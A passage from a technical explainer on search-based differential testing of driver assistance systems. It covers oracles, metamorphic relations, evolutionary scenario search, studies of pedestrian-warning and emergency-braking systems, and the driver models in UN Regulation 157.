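# Search-based differential testing of driver assistance systems and learned models

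## The oracle problem, driver assistance systems and evolutionary search

Search-based differential testing finds failures in software whose correct behaviour nobody can fully specify in advance. A tester runs two systems on the same scenario, scores how much worse the first does than the second, and uses an evolutionary algorithm (a search procedure modelled on natural selection) to generate new scenarios with high scores. The first system is the *system under test*, which is either a driver assistance system in a car or a learned model such as an image classifier. The second is the *reference*, which may be an earlier version of the same software, a different product, a model of a human driver or a program that plans the car's path. Most of the method's difficulties arise because the reference may itself be wrong.

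### What driver assistance systems do

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a forward collision is imminent. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US road safety regulator, distinguishes two forms. Dynamic brake support adds braking force when the driver brakes too weakly, and crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver does not. Lane keeping assistance detects that the car is about to drift out of its lane and brings it back by steering or by braking individual wheels. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to keep a pre-set distance from the vehicle in front.

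In all of these the human remains the driver. SAE's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The boundary between assistance and automated driving lies between Levels 2 and 3. According to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), up to Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is driving whenever the feature is on, even if they are not steering or using the pedals, and must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, although at Level 3 the human must take over when the feature requests it.

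Some features don't fit this scale well. SAE excludes emergency braking and lane keeping assistance from its definition of driving automation because they intervene only momentarily, while NHTSA lists lane keeping as continuous assistance, alongside adaptive cruise control. Testers can work with inconsistent labels, but they must decide what the human in the simulated car does. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that, at the lower levels, whether a hazard ends in harm depends partly on the driver's reaction. A simulated driver who never brakes exercises crash imminent braking, while one who brakes too gently exercises dynamic brake support, so the same software can pass with one driver and fail with the other.

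In this kind of testing, a *scenario* is a parameterised description of road, weather, traffic and starting states that a simulator can execute. Zhang and colleagues call the number of scenarios a car may encounter "virtually infinite" and rule out validation by miles driven. Testers therefore choose a type of situation, give each parameter a range, and search those ranges for values that cause problems.

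### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 rely on a formal specification of the right behaviour, and 245 derive the oracle from something else, such as documentation or a previous version of the program. In another 76, the oracle detects only obvious faults such as crashes. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, which leaves a person to inspect the results.

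Nobody can write a complete specification for driving. When the car in front slows down, the car behind may brake early and gently, brake later and harder, or change lane, and a reasonable examiner would accept any of these. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a new situation, and that a fixed set of rules generally cannot capture every nuance of safe behaviour.

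Testers can still write partial rules, and two definitions from Barr and colleagues help explain how such rules fail. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and let G(a) mean that a is correct. G is an ideal oracle, which nobody has except in trivial cases.

- The oracle is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a). Whatever it accepts is correct, so no failure slips through.
- The oracle is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a). It accepts everything that is correct, so it raises no false alarms.

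The rule "no collision" has neither property. It passes a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, and it fails a car that could not have stopped because a pedestrian stepped out two metres ahead.

### Pseudo-oracles and differential testing

Some programs are written to compute answers that nobody knows. To test them, Davis and Weyuker proposed a *pseudo-oracle* in 1981, a second version of the program whose output a tester can compare with the output of the first. Either a different team writes the second version, or the same team writes it in a different language.

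McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) described such comparisons on an industrial scale, using C compilers at the computer manufacturer DIGITAL. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. McKeeman's generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and a script compared the translated programs' output. Any difference was a possible bug. Nobody had to work out the expected output, so the method replaced human effort with computer time.

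*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a five-line example of a compiler bug. A function sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y. It should return 0, for "false", but the version of the GCC compiler that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux produced code that returned 1. The unmodified GCC on which Ubuntu had based its version did not have the bug, so a tester who compiled the function with both would have seen different results. Yang and colleagues compared compilers in this way on random programs and reported more than 325 bugs over three years.

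A disagreement of this sort proves that at least one compiler is wrong, but not which one. Most of the bugs McKeeman found were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. With three or more compilers, a tester can take a vote, but the majority is probably, not certainly, right.

The proof holds only if both programs are deterministic and implement the same specification, and the input is valid and has exactly one right result. C does not guarantee this. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard, which leave a program without meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Their generator had to avoid all of them. McKeeman instead reran each suspicious program with extra checks inserted and discarded it if it broke the standard.

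Agreement between compilers proves much less than disagreement. If two compilers make the same mistake, they print the same wrong number and the comparison misses the error. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers do this on a generated program, but they concede that they would miss a wrong answer shared by all the compilers. Other experiments have found that independently written programs do share failures.

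By the two definitions above, an oracle that accepts whenever two outputs agree is unsound where both are wrong and incomplete where several answers are right. Compiler testers can largely remove the incompleteness through their choice of inputs, but testers of driving systems cannot, because two well-built systems will brake at slightly different moments in almost any scenario. That difference alone is not evidence against either system, so testers need a coarser comparison. They usually compute a *safety margin* for each run, a number that is positive when the run is safe and negative when it violates a requirement. A *discrepancy* is a scenario in which the two systems receive different verdicts or their margins differ by more than a set tolerance.

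The comparison also helps testers identify avoidable collisions. Some car collisions are unavoidable, unlike compiler crashes, about which McKeeman writes, "A crash is never the right answer." A single run can't show whether a collision was avoidable. If the system under test hits an obstacle and the reference, with the same car and starting state, stops in time, the tester knows that the collision was avoidable.

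### Metamorphic relations

A tester who has no second system can compare a system with itself. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule on how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Take a program f that should compute the sine of a number. Without a trusted table of sines, nobody can tell whether its answer for 1.3 is right. But the sine repeats every 2π, so f(x) and f(x + 2π) must be equal, and a tester can check that for any x. Yousefizadeh and colleagues write the general form as

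ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If two inputs stand in the input relation *ir*, their outputs must stand in the output relation *or*. For the sine function, *ir* is x₂ = x₁ + 2π and *or* is equality. In a driving example, *ir* could be "the same scenario with rain added" and *or* "the car drives no faster than before". A car that drives faster in the rain violates the relation, even if it hits nothing and nobody knows the ideal speed for either run.

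Such rules catch only some faults. A program that returns 0 for every x satisfies the sine rule, and a car that never moves satisfies the rain rule. The rain rule is also less certain than the sine rule, because it rests on a judgement about good driving and may have exceptions.

Metamorphic relations and differential testing combine well. Yousefizadeh and colleagues built CoCoMagic, a tool that compares two versions of a driving system on a scenario and on an altered copy of it, and searches for cases in which one version violates a metamorphic relation much more than the other. They added the relation because a plain comparison reveals a change in behaviour but not whether the change matters for safety.

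### One generation of an evolutionary search

McKeeman could rely on random inputs because running millions of small programs was feasible. Driving simulations take longer, so testers use the result of each run to choose the next inputs.

In an invented braking scenario with two parameters, a car is travelling at speed v, between 10 and 30 m/s, when a stationary obstacle appears at distance d, between 10 and 80 m. The emergency braking system under test takes 0.8 seconds to react and then slows the car at 8 m/s². The safety margin is the distance left between the car and the obstacle once the car has stopped. If the car hits the obstacle, the margin is negative, and its size is the extra distance the car would have needed to stop. The margin equals d − 0.8v − v²/16, but the search algorithm has no access to this formula and receives only the margin's value after each simulated run.

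The algorithm begins with a *population* of four random scenarios. Each scenario gets a *fitness*, the score that the search is designed to raise. For simplicity, the fitness here is the negative of the safety margin of the system under test, so more dangerous runs score higher.

| Scenario | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Safety margin (m) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60 | 41.4 | −41.4 |
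| B | 20 | 50 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| C | 24 | 70 | 14.8 | −14.8 |
| D | 16 | 30 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

All four runs are safe. *Selection* picks parents, giving fitter scenarios better odds. A common method is to draw random pairs and keep the fitter scenario from each. If A is paired with B and C with D, then B and D become parents. *Crossover* mixes their parameters. One child takes B's speed and D's distance (20 and 30), and the other takes D's speed and B's distance (16 and 50). *Mutation* makes small random changes. Here it changes the first child's distance from 30 to 33 and leaves the second child unchanged.

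The simulator runs both children. The first needs 41 metres to stop but has only 33, so its margin is −8 metres and the search has found its first collision. The second stops with 21.2 metres to spare. The algorithm keeps the four fittest of the six scenarios (the first child, D, B and C) to start the next generation.

If it keeps running, this search will drift towards the highest speed and the shortest distance. At 30 metres per second, these brakes need 56 metres to stop the car even with no reaction delay, and the obstacle is 10 metres away. The fitness ranks this unavoidable collision above every other case. A reference with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can be added for comparison. At 20 metres per second and a distance of 33 metres, it stops with 2 metres to spare, so the collision found above is a discrepancy worth an engineer's time. In the unavoidable case,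 the reference crashes too, so there is no discrepancy. There are several ways to include the reference's margin in the fitness, and they lead the search to different scenarios.

Practical scenarios have many more parameters, and a plain evolutionary algorithm becomes inefficient as their number grows. CoCoMagic splits the search between two populations, one of scenarios and one of alterations such as a change of weather or an added pedestrian. A complete test needs both a scenario and an alteration, so the algorithm scores each member jointly with partners from the other population.

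Sometimes a tester has two goals and no good way to weigh one against the other, for example a bad result for the system under test and a comfortable one for the reference. *Pareto dominance* compares scenarios without merging the goals into one number. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. In the braking example, speed 20 with distance 33 gives margins of −8 for the system and +2 for the reference, while speed 16 with distance 24 gives −4.8 and +3.2. Neither dominates the other, since each is better on one goal. Speed 12 with distance 15 gives −3.6 and +2.4, so the speed-16 scenario dominates it by being better on both goals. A multi-objective search favours scenarios that no other dominates, and returns a set of trade-offs rather than a single best scenario.

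### The whole procedure

The tester first specifies which scenario parameters vary, over what ranges, and what the simulated driver does. The tester then chooses a reference and a requirement on which to judge both systems, runs the two from identical starting states, and computes a safety margin for each. A fitness function turns the margins into a score, and the evolutionary algorithm generates new scenarios from the high-scoring ones until the allotted simulation runs are used up. People then rerun each candidate failure, work out whether the system under test, the reference or the simulator was at fault, and remove whatever is not needed to reproduce the failure. McKeeman's tools cut test programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few lines, often using 10,000 or more compilations. Duplicates also have to be removed, because a random tester will keep finding the same bug until somebody fixes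 it, and a search that rewards high scores is even more likely to return to it.

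## Searching a simulator for failures of a driver assistance system

The simplest form of the search has no reference and computes fitness only from one system's runs, as in the invented braking scenario. The tester must still decide which numbers describe a scenario and which measurements count as danger. Both decisions carry over to any later comparison with a reference.

### Turning a traffic situation into numbers

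Crossover and mutation work on numbers, so the tester first writes each scenario as a list of numbers, or vector. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues used five numbers per scenario to test PeVi, a camera system that warns the driver about pedestrians and animals when visibility is poor. They worked with IEE, a company that develops driver assistance systems, and ran their scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator that models vehicles, pedestrians and sensors.

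| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| v_c | Speed of the car | 3.5 to 90 km/h |
| x₀ | Pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car | 20 to 85 m |
| y₀ | Pedestrian's starting distance to the side of the car | 2 to 15 m |
| θ | Direction in which the pedestrian walks | 40° to 160° |
| v_p | Speed of the pedestrian | 3.5 to 18 km/h |

IEE's engineers considered light, weather, road shape, trees and parked cars important too. But PreScan let a program change only the car and the pedestrian, and a person had to set everything else by hand. The search could therefore find a PeVi failure in fog only if someone had already turned the fog on.

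Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) overcame this limit in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, which tested an automatic emergency braking system, again in PreScan. They kept the five numbers, with somewhat different ranges, and added precipitation, fog, visibility and road shape. These four take their values from fixed lists, which allow 11,242 combinations, not counting speeds and positions.

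Many combinations make no sense, so the scenario also needs constraints. Without fog, visibility must be 300 metres. The pedestrian must start 60 to 95 metres along the road on a ramp, and 32 to 50 metres along it on a curve. Ordinary crossover would soon break these rules, for instance by giving a new scenario the ramp from one parent and the pedestrian's position from the other. The team's crossover therefore mixes only speeds, positions and walking direction, and where possible it pairs parents with the same road. When mutation changes the fog, it also picks a matching visibility. If a number leaves its range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest limit.

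A vector can also describe behaviour over time. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each of the other vehicles a speed and a manoeuvre for every second of the scenario. The manoeuvre is either going straight or changing to the left or right lane. Two vehicles over 20 seconds need 80 numbers. Such a vector can represent far more varied traffic than one that describes a pedestrian walking in a straight line, including traffic that no real driver would produce.

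### Measuring danger

A yes-or-no result such as "collision" cannot guide the search, because all safe runs score the same. Testers therefore prefer measurements that change gradually as a run becomes more dangerous.

The *minimum distance* is the smallest gap between the car and another road user during a run of length T:

D_min = min D(t), for t from 0 to T

The *time to collision* at a given moment is the time left until impact if both road users keep their current speed and path. For a car that is catching up with another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

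TTC(t) = gap(t) / (v_car(t) − v_ahead(t))

A car 30 metres behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The search again uses the lowest value in the run, TTC_min.

For lane departure, let d_lat(t) be the distance between the middle of the car and the middle of its lane. If the car is parallel to the lane, it touches a line once d_lat exceeds half the difference between the lane's width L and the car's width w. This gives a safety margin of

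(L − w)/2 − max |d_lat(t)|

In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide can drift 0.85 metres before the margin reaches zero.

The minimum distance is the same whether a car passes a pedestrian at walking pace or at 90 km/h. It is also zero for every collision, so it doesn't distinguish a light touch from a fatal impact. Impact speed does rank collisions, but it can't guide the search until one occurs. In the emergency braking study, every run without a collision had the same impact speed of −1.

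Testers can also go wrong when they summarise a run. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, take averages over the whole run and add them up with weights:

score = ω₀ · (average distance to the other vehicle) + ω₁ · (average distance from the lane centre) + ω₂ · (average angle to the lane)

An average can hide a near miss. If another vehicle stays 30 metres away for 19 seconds and comes within 1 metre for one second, the average distance is 28.6 metres, while the minimum is 1 metre. The weights, which Kim and colleagues set by experiment, are also a problem because they convert metres and degrees into a common unit with no physical meaning.

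### PeVi: skipping simulations with a surrogate model

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues avoided weights by keeping three objectives separate. PeVi must show a red warning when a pedestrian is inside the acute warning area, a rectangle in front of the car that is 60 to 168 metres long, depending on speed. The search tried to minimise the distance between pedestrian and car, the distance between pedestrian and acute warning area, and the time to collision. It ran NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective algorithm that ranks scenarios by Pareto dominance. If neither of two scenarios dominates the other, the one that differs more from the rest ranks higher.

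These objectives measure how dangerous the encounter is, but not how well PeVi handles it. PeVi only issues warnings, and in these scenarios the car and the pedestrian keep a constant speed whether or not it warns, so a run in which PeVi warns in good time gets the same three values as one in which it misses the pedestrian. The search therefore collects dangerous encounters, and the tester checks PeVi's output in each.

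One simulation took two minutes on average on a laptop, and the team allowed 150 minutes for a search, enough for about 75 simulations. To avoid spending simulations on unpromising scenarios, they trained a surrogate model for each objective. A surrogate model is a fast learned predictor of a simulation's result, in this case a small neural network. The search algorithm uses the predictions to discard scenarios that have little chance of surviving into the next generation, and simulates only the rest.

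1. For each new scenario, the networks predict the three objectives. Every prediction has an error margin that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Low values are what the search wants, so the prediction minus the margin is the optimistic value and the prediction plus the margin is the pessimistic value.
2. The algorithm puts the new scenarios in a pool with the ten best from the previous generation, whose true values it already has.
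3. It ranks the pool, using true values for simulated scenarios and optimistic values for the others.
4. If a simulated scenario ranks first, the algorithm keeps it for the next generation and returns to step 3 with the rest. No unsimulated scenario ranked higher, even on its optimistic values.
5. If an unsimulated scenario ranks first, the algorithm simulates the one with the best pessimistic values, replaces its predictions with true values and returns to step 3.
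6. When it has kept ten scenarios, it discards the remainder, including those that it never simulated.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the search has one objective, minimum distance, and two places in the next generation. Scenarios A and B have true values of 1.0 and 3.0 metres. The surrogate predicts 2.0 ± 0.5 for C and 6.0 ± 1.0 for D. On optimistic values the order is A (1.0), C (1.5), B (3.0), D (5.0), so the algorithm keeps A. C ranks first among the rest but has not been simulated. Its pessimistic value (2.5) is also better than D's (7.0), so the algorithm simulates C and gets 2.2 metres. This is still lower than B's value, so C takes the second place and D is never simulated. If D's true value was 0.5 metres, the search has discarded its most dangerous scenario.

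The team proved that, given the same candidates, the surrogate version selects the same scenarios as plain NSGA-II as long as no true value is better than its optimistic prediction. With a 95% margin, each prediction has a 2.5% chance of missing in this way, and the team concluded that the two versions agree in about 97.5% of generations. That estimate is too favourable, because each generation involves thirty predictions. If the errors were independent, about half of all generations would contain at least one miss, though many misses would not affect which scenarios survive.

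The surrogates reduced the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9, which allows nine or ten generations in 150 minutes instead of seven or eight. The team ran each method 40 times and compared hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs the best scenarios cover. From 30 minutes onwards, the surrogate version was significantly better than random search. Its average was also higher than that of plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its worst run was much better than the worst run of plain NSGA-II. This matters to a tester who has time for only one run, although a single worst run is weak evidence.

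The 150 minutes also exclude the time spent on the 1,000 earlier simulations used to train the networks, which at two minutes each take about 33 hours. A tester makes up that time only by using the same surrogates in many searches. This is feasible for PeVi because a new version of the warning software does not change how the car and the pedestrian move. A new version of a braking system changes that motion, so the tester may have to train the surrogates again.

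The searches also produced scenarios with fog, snow, curves and roadside objects, and the team showed a selection to IEE's experts. In each selected scenario, PeVi either missed a pedestrian in the acute warning area or detected them just before the collision. The experts had not come up with these scenarios in manual testing.

### Emergency braking: guiding the search with decision trees

The emergency braking system acts on the car, so its performance affects the objectives. Following the system's specification, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues defined a critical scenario as one in which the pedestrian comes within 50 centimetres of the camera's field of view, the system is more than 50% certain that the object is a pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. This definition covers cases in which the system recognises the pedestrian but the car does not slow down enough.

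With nine variables, a search can run entirely within a part of the space where little goes wrong. The team used decision trees to redirect it. A decision tree repeatedly splits a set of examples using simple conditions until most examples in each group have the same label. In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were critical. The share was 2% on straight roads, ramps and the tightest curves, but 69% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres where a pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more at an angle below 218.6°.

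The algorithm starts with 100 varied scenarios, runs five generations of NSGA-II over the whole space, and builds the first tree from all the scenarios simulated so far. It then runs five generations inside each group where more than half of the scenarios are critical, builds a new tree from all the results, and repeats. In 24 hours, at about 1.2 minutes per simulation, it built five to seven trees.

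The team compared NSGA-II with and without trees, running each method 15 times for 24 hours. Across all runs, plain NSGA-II produced 708 distinct scenarios, of which 411 were critical. The version with trees produced 1,045, of which 731 were critical, an increase of 78% in critical scenarios. Two of the three standard measures of search quality also showed a significant difference. Scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in one variable with a fixed list of values, or clearly differed in a speed, position or angle, so several critical scenarios may reveal the same fault.

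The trees also help engineers understand the failures. One of the final regions covered curves with a radius of 15 to 40 metres, car speeds above 36 km/h and pedestrian speeds below 6.1 km/h. Three IEE engineers found this plausible because on a curve the pedestrian enters the camera's view late. They suggested a wider field of view or a second camera. Early trees had not marked curved roads as critical. The team investigated and found an error in the system's time-to-collision output that had led them to label some real collisions as harmless.

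Over a run, the critical regions shrank from 17.2% of the space to 3.5%, and the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. The team calculated these figures on the scenarios they had used to build the trees, so the figures do not measure how well a tree would predict new scenarios.

### SafeDrive: failures between features

Modern cars run several assistance features at once, and these can send conflicting commands to the brakes. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues tested two versions of SafeDrive, an IEE system with cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An integration component decides which feature's command reaches the brakes, accelerator and steering, and the two versions use different rules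 to resolve conflicts.

The scenario again had nine variables, now including a car ahead, a traffic sign and the density of fog. The system had to meet five requirements: hit no pedestrian, hit no car, stop at stop signs, respect the speed limit and keep a safe distance. For each requirement and each branch in the integration component's code, the team defined a separate objective. It combines three distances, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

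- *Branch distance* BD shows how far the run is from executing the branch.
- *Override distance* UOD shows how far the integration component is from replacing a feature's command with a less safe one, such as 40% braking when pedestrian protection ordered 80%.
- *Failure distance* FD shows how far the car is from violating the requirement.

The objective Ω adds them in stages:

- Ω = BD + 2 if the run has not reached the branch;
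- Ω = UOD + 1 if it has reached the branch but without an unsafe override;
- Ω = FD if both have happened.

When Ω reaches zero, the car has violated a requirement while the integration component was overriding the feature responsible for that requirement. The search algorithm, FITEST, looks for one test per objective. In each generation it keeps only the scenario closest to each unmet objective, so the population and the number of simulations shrink as objectives are met.

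The team used FITEST with three sets of objectives, for 20 runs of 12 hours on each version of SafeDrive. The table gives the average number of interaction failures per run.

| Objectives | SafeDrive version 1 | SafeDrive version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, override and failure | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branch and failure | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branch only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The search covered every branch of the integration component with all three sets of objectives, so full code coverage did not ensure that it found the failures. The team did not compare FITEST with another search algorithm, so the gain is due to the objectives. The full set unsurprisingly finds more interaction failures, since it includes a distance designed for them. IEE's experts examined four failures chosen at random and confirmed that interactions had caused all four. They had not known about any of these failures.

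The most important detail for differential testing is that the team counted a scenario as an interaction failure only if the complete system violated a requirement and the responsible feature, running alone on the same scenario, did not. The single feature's run served as a reference, showing that the car could have met the requirement. The team made this check after the search, and it did not influence the fitness. The check also had a weakness, because switching off the other features changes more than the conflict between them. Without cruise control, for example, the car may reach the pedestrian at a different moment and miss them by luck.

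### Finding different kinds of failure

Another problem is that a search can find many collisions of the same kind. Two studies from 2026 that address this both tested Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo is a Level 4 system, so it drives without a human supervisor, but the search methods would work the same way for driver assistance.

Chen and colleagues observed that AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool that rewards small distances, kept breeding from a few similar near misses. They changed the first target from collisions to *conflicts*, situations in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. In the first stage, the fitness is simply the number of conflicts in the scenario. After five rounds, the algorithm takes the scenario with the most conflicts into a second stage, which tries to turn them into collisions by making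 other vehicles brake or accelerate shortly before the meeting point. The second fitness is

F = (1/N) · Σ(t_c − Δtᵢ) + (t_c − Δt_min)

Here N is the number of conflicts, t_c is the three-second limit, Δtᵢ is the time gap in conflict i, and Δt_min is the smallest gap. For example, gaps of 2.5 and 0.5 seconds are 0.5 and 2.5 seconds below the limit. These differences average 1.5, and adding 2.5 for the smallest gap gives F = 4.

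The team ran each method three times for 1,600 search steps, on a straight road with two other vehicles. The table shows averages and includes a second earlier tool, MOSAT, for comparison.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage search found twice as many types. When the team removed the first stage, the averages fell to 197 collisions and 7 types, which suggests that the conflict search is responsible for much of the variety. However, the team ran each method only three times, and the two-stage search found only two more types than MOSAT.

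Kim and colleagues used Apollo's source code to vary their tests. Apollo's planning software sorts traffic into 14 situations, such as lane following or a stop sign, and the code allows 80 transitions between them. The team could reproduce 30 of these transitions in the simulator. They combined the 30 with the behaviour of one other vehicle to make 712 starting scenarios, then mutated these into 20,635 test cases. They found hazardous behaviour in 520 of the test cases and traced it by hand to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared.

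SafePlanner reports a failure when the car collides, stands still for too long, or does not complete its task. By the team's classification, at least 407 of the 520 cases involved no collision, so a search for collisions alone would have missed most of them. In one case, Apollo needed to change lanes to reach its destination. Its planner accepts a neighbouring lane only if the lane centres are less than 3.8 metres apart, and on this map they were 3.88 metres apart. The planner never attempted the change and did not report that it could not make it.

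### Collisions that no system could have avoided

A search that rewards only danger drifts towards unavoidable collisions, as in the invented braking scenario, and the ranges used for PeVi already include some. For example, a car could be travelling at 90 km/h when a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side runs straight across the road at 18 km/h. They would meet after 0.8 seconds. If emergency braking slowed the car at 8 m/s² from the first instant, it would cover the 20 metres in 0.94 seconds. By then the pedestrian would be only 0.7 metres past the middle of the car's path, and a car 1.8 metres wide would still hit them, at 63 km/h. The search nevertheless ranks this scenario among the best, because its minimum distance is zero and its time to collision is below one second.

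Ben Abdessalem and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits may make some critical behaviour of the emergency braking system unavoidable, and suggest that the car could warn the driver to slow down in such places. They don't report how many of the 731 critical scenarios were avoidable. Unavoidable collisions seem likely on curves where the pedestrian comes into view late, so many of the scenarios could have been unavoidable.

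Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *DYNNPC* that most search tools fix the movements of other vehicles before the simulation starts, so those vehicles cannot react to the car under test. They may hit it from behind while it is standing still, or run a red light at high speed and cross its path. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a search generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, and the people who diagnosed them found that other vehicles had caused every one.

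Their own tool, DynNPC, lets the other vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the simulation, but they must obey traffic lights, and a vehicle ahead of the car under test may slow down only if it is at least 30 metres away. In 12-hour experiments with Apollo 8.0, the team compared DynNPC with four earlier tools, AV-Fuzzer, AutoFuzz, CRISCO and BehAVExplor. The share of violations that Apollo itself had caused was on average 2.25 times as high with DynNPC as with the earlier tools. DynNPC also found at least 40% more distinct patterns of such violations.

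Neither result gives a rate of unavoidable collisions, because a collision can be another driver's fault and still be avoidable. When one driver runs a red light, for example, an attentive driver with the right of way may still be able to brake. If testers discard every collision that another vehicle caused, they also discard cases in which the system under test should have prevented the harm. DynNPC's limits also exclude useful tests. A car that brakes hard 15 metres ahead is a good test of emergency braking, but the 30-metre rule excludes it.

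To show that a collision was avoidable, a tester has to show that the car could have done something safe instead. Kim and colleagues calculated this for one type of collision, in which Apollo hit a stopped vehicle. Apollo detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 metres away and needed about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². It had enough room, but the software that smooths the car's path prevented full braking. This calculation is easy for a stationary obstacle on a straight road, but much harder for hundreds of scenarios with curves, several moving vehicles and late detections. It is unnecessary if a reference stops in time in the same scenario.

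## Choosing the reference

When the reference stops in time and the system under test does not, the comparison is useful only if both faced the same task. A reference with better brakes, or with advance information about when a pedestrian would step out, may have avoided a collision that no real system could have. The tester therefore needs to know what information the reference had and what car it was driving, as well as how much computing time a run takes and where the reference is likely to be wrong.

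The reference's errors matter more in some uses than in others. A tester can treat the reference as a *witness*, taking its run only as proof that a safe outcome was possible. The reference can then drive badly in every other scenario, provided that it avoided this collision by means that the system under test also had. If the tester instead treats it as a *norm*, taking its output as the correct behaviour and counting every departure from it as an error, the reference has to be right every time.

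### Earlier versions and other settings

The previous release of the same software is usually the easiest reference to obtain. It receives the same sensor data and controls the same simulated car, so a discrepancy must come from the software change, or from chance if reruns can give different results. Each scenario needs two full simulations.

The reference can be an earlier version of the same system, as in CoCoMagic. If the old version stops for an obstacle and the new one hits it, the update has probably introduced a fault, and engineers can look for it in the list of changes. If only the new version stops, the search has found an improvement. The main weakness of this reference is that the two versions share most of their code and therefore many of their faults, so comparing them doesn't help testers find faults that were there from the start.

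The tester can also run the same version with different settings, such as a longer following distance or an earlier braking threshold, or with some features switched off, as in the check for interaction failures in SafeDrive. The cost and the car are again the same. A discrepancy means the failure depends on the settings, so recalibration may remove it.

A setting that works in one scenario may be useless in general. An emergency brake that reacts to every faint radar echo will stop the car for the obstacle in this scenario, but also for a metal bridge in the next. The run is still a valid witness, because the car did stop, but no manufacturer could sell a car with that setting. The problem gets worse if the tester runs a second search over the settings until one avoids the collision.

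### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

A model of a human driver is a set of formulas that determine when a driver notices a danger and how hard they brake. The best-documented examples are in Regulation 157 from UNECE, the UN commission that administers international vehicle rules. The regulation concerns automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that drive the car within its lane, and not driver assistance in general. It requires such a system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. As guidance on which collisions those are, it offers two driver models and applies them to three situations:

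- *Cut-in:* another vehicle suddenly moves into the lane in front of the car.
- *Cut-out:* the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one.
- *Deceleration:* the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

Both models brake for an obstacle but never steer around it. Their values for a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1.0 are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 (Fuzzy Safety Model) |
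|---|---|---|
| Perceives a risk in a cut-in | Other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane; dangerous if time to collision is below 2 s | Other vehicle is on course to enter the car's path before the car has passed it, and the gap is too short |
| Perceives a risk in a cut-out | Departing vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the lane centre; dangerous up to a time headway of 2 s | Gap is too short, but no reaction before the departing vehicle passes the same 0.375 m |
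| Perceives a risk when the vehicle ahead brakes | Deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² | Gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to evaluate the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), or 0.85 g (8.3 m/s²) once a vehicle that cuts in is fully in front of the car | 6 m/s² |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full braking | 12.65 m/s² more per second |

Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed. Model 1 either does nothing or brakes fully. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that the model's parameters come from emergency braking experiments with trained drivers.

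Model 2, which the European Commission's research centre proposed in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, can also brake gently. It calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, PFS, measures whether the car could stop safely if the other vehicle braked as hard as possible, which the model takes to be 7 m/s². With v for the car's speed and u for the other vehicle's speed, in metres per second, the limits are

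d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 · 4) − u²/(2 · 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 · 6) − u²/(2 · 7)

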